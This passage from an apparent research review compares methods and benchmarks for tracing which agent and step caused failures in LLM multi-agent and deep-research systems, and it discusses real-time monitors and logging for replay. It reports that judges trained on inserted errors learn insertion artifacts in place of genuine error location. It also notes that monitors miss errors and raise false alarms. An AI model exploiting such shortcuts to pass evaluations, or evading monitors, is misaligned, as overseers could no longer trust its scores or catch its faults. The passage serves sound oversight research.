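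Methods still identify the responsible agent more accurately than the decisive step, but the gap has narrowed. On the generated teams' short runs, it fell from about 38 percentage points to 13–17. On Magentic-One, it fell from about 50 to 28–41, and both new methods still miss about two thirds of the decisive steps. Some of the gap is unavoidable because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a judge can name the right agent and still choose the wrong one of its many steps.

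EMFA's lead over BLADE in finding the decisive step amounts to just one of the 58 Magentic-One runs. The judge seems to matter more than the procedure around it. Jev found 24.1% of the decisive steps for Magentic-One and 50.0% for the generated teams simply by reading the whole log, so BLADE's audit accounts for only a small part of the improvement since 2025. Adding the audit to a plain dependency map still raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on four sets of runs.

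Labels limit how high these scores can go. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 for tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in a newer benchmark have more than one acceptable attribution, as the contract example would.

### Injected failures are easier to trace

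On the newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the gap has almost disappeared. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They know which step they altered, so they don't have to guess the label. On the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, BLADE correctly identified the responsible agent in 84.0% of cases and the step in 80.9%. On runs from DyLAN, a system whose agents debate, the figures were 59.2% and 56.6%.

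The way builders insert errors may make them easier to find. Guo and colleagues found that Magentic-One's progress record revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed the record before testing BLADE.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found subtler clues in two other systems from the same benchmark. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each step's reasoning. The classifier was given one step at a time, so it could not compare a step with the rest of the run, but it identified the altered step in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from the other. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, identified it in 58.8% of runs from the first system.

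Judges trained on labels from inserted errors can learn to spot clues left by the insertion instead of learning to locate the error. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Judges trained on these runs scored 99.7–100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The untrained judges they tested lost at most 9 points. BLADE needs no training, so these results don't show that it relied on such clues, but they make high scores on inserted errors weak evidence of how well a method locates natural ones.

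Scoring rules that give partial credit can also hide large differences in accuracy. In Aegis, a benchmark where several agents may be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a partial-credit measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Finding where a research agent went wrong

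Research agents are harder to audit because failed searches and wrong guesses are a normal part of the work. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the passages that did real harm. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which gave 2,790 traces. They then divided each trace into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim. Two language models flagged spans that might be faulty, and two experts checked these against the trace and added any they thought the models had missed. From the traces with errors, they selected 1,000 for a benchmark, TELBench, with about 12 spans each.

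One question asked for the total points in a snooker match and described the match by its scoring, its referee and the year the loser turned professional. In the first span, the agent proposed the 2021 UK Championship final before checking these conditions. In the third, it called that match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong had turned professional, although Zhao won the final. By the seventh span, it was using Zhao's date to satisfy the condition about the loser, and in the eighth it finished with the same wrong match. Most judges that simply read the trace flagged only the seventh span, where the contradiction was plain.

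Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, follows claims instead of judging spans one by one. It records where each claim appears and where the agent starts to rely on it, and checks whether anything in the trace supports it. It then marks the spans that depend on unsupported or contradicted claims. In the snooker case, DRIFT found all four faulty spans with two of the models tested. The table compares DRIFT with a single reading by the same model. F1 combines the share of flagged spans that are faulty with the share of faulty spans found.

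| Judge | F1, single reading | F1, DRIFT | First error found, single reading | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent given the same task, used more tokens than DRIFT with three of the four models, but its F1 was 15 to 30 points lower. However, the instructions for the single reading asked for a sparse set of errors, which may have reduced the number it found.

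Finding the first error remains difficult even with DRIFT. On the 400 hardest traces, the best score was 12.0%. Finding that error matters most to a developer, because repairing the seventh span of the snooker search, for example, would not have led the agent to the right match.

A correct final answer can also lead judges to overlook an error. In another trace, a subagent reported, without visible evidence, that a historian had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad. The main agent repeated this as verified, and the final answer was right. In many of the single readings, the judge found no error.

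A judge that shares an agent's false belief has even less chance of noticing the error. The benchmark's labels may miss such errors too, because the experts started from errors that language models had proposed. Any error that both people and models overlook would be missing from the benchmark and would not count against any judge. EMFA shows no obvious sign that a judge does worse on failures produced by its own model. It worked best with GPT-4o as the judge, even though GPT-4o had also produced the failed runs. However, EMFA's prompts may simply suit that model.

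### Monitoring a run in progress

A monitor has to flag a problem before anyone knows the result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the judge that read one step at a time worked much like a monitor. On the generated teams, it found 25.5% of the decisive steps when it had the correct answer to the task and 15.3% when it didn't.

AFTraj, one of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao audited, tests monitoring directly. After each new turn, the monitor reports whether the run has gone wrong and, if so, where. Its first alarm counts as correct if it identifies the labelled turn. The test has 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures.

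| Monitor | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier that uses internal activity has the best overall score, 62.0%, only because inserted errors make up two thirds of the test. If they made up less than 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would come first. Part of the classifiers' advantage on inserted errors may come from the tasks, since every coding failure was inserted. On agentic tasks alone, that advantage was much smaller and no longer statistically clear.

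These scores cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a healthy one. Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of sound steps would interrupt about 26% of healthy 30-step runs (1 − 0.99³⁰).

A correct alarm may also be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found at least one faulty span in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer, so a monitor that stopped every run at its first error would stop many that were going to succeed. An alarm could instead trigger a quick check, such as opening the source again. Such checks would probably be most useful when the agent chooses between candidates or writes its final answer, where 60.5% and 51.8% of spans were faulty, compared with only 2.9% of the spans spent searching.

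Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. The consistency floor can reveal that two models share an error, and WARG can show that a generator relied on documents the retriever ranked low, but neither identifies which claim is false.

### What to log

A log of messages alone is not enough to identify the cause of many failures. When an agent loses track of an instruction, for example, only a record of its exact input can show whether the framework or the model was at fault. Who&When's logs contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. A successor, TraceElephant, also records the context each agent saw at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

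To trace a failure, developers need a record of each component's full input and output, its instructions and the model version at every step. In a RAG system, the record needs to include the text of the retrieved passages, because someone may edit a source document, such as a staff handbook, before anyone investigates the wrong answer. It also helps if each message records which earlier message or document its claims came from. BLADE and EMFA have to infer these links with a language model, which can get them wrong.

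To replay a run from a given point, the system has to save the model's settings, the tools' responses, the position of any random number sequence, and the state of files, databases and calendars at that point. Developers should then compare an unchanged replay with the original run before they test any explanation of the failure.

The log should also record causes outside the agents, such as tool outages and grading mistakes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs when preparing a test set because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A judge required to name an agent for every failure would have wrongly blamed one in each of those runs.
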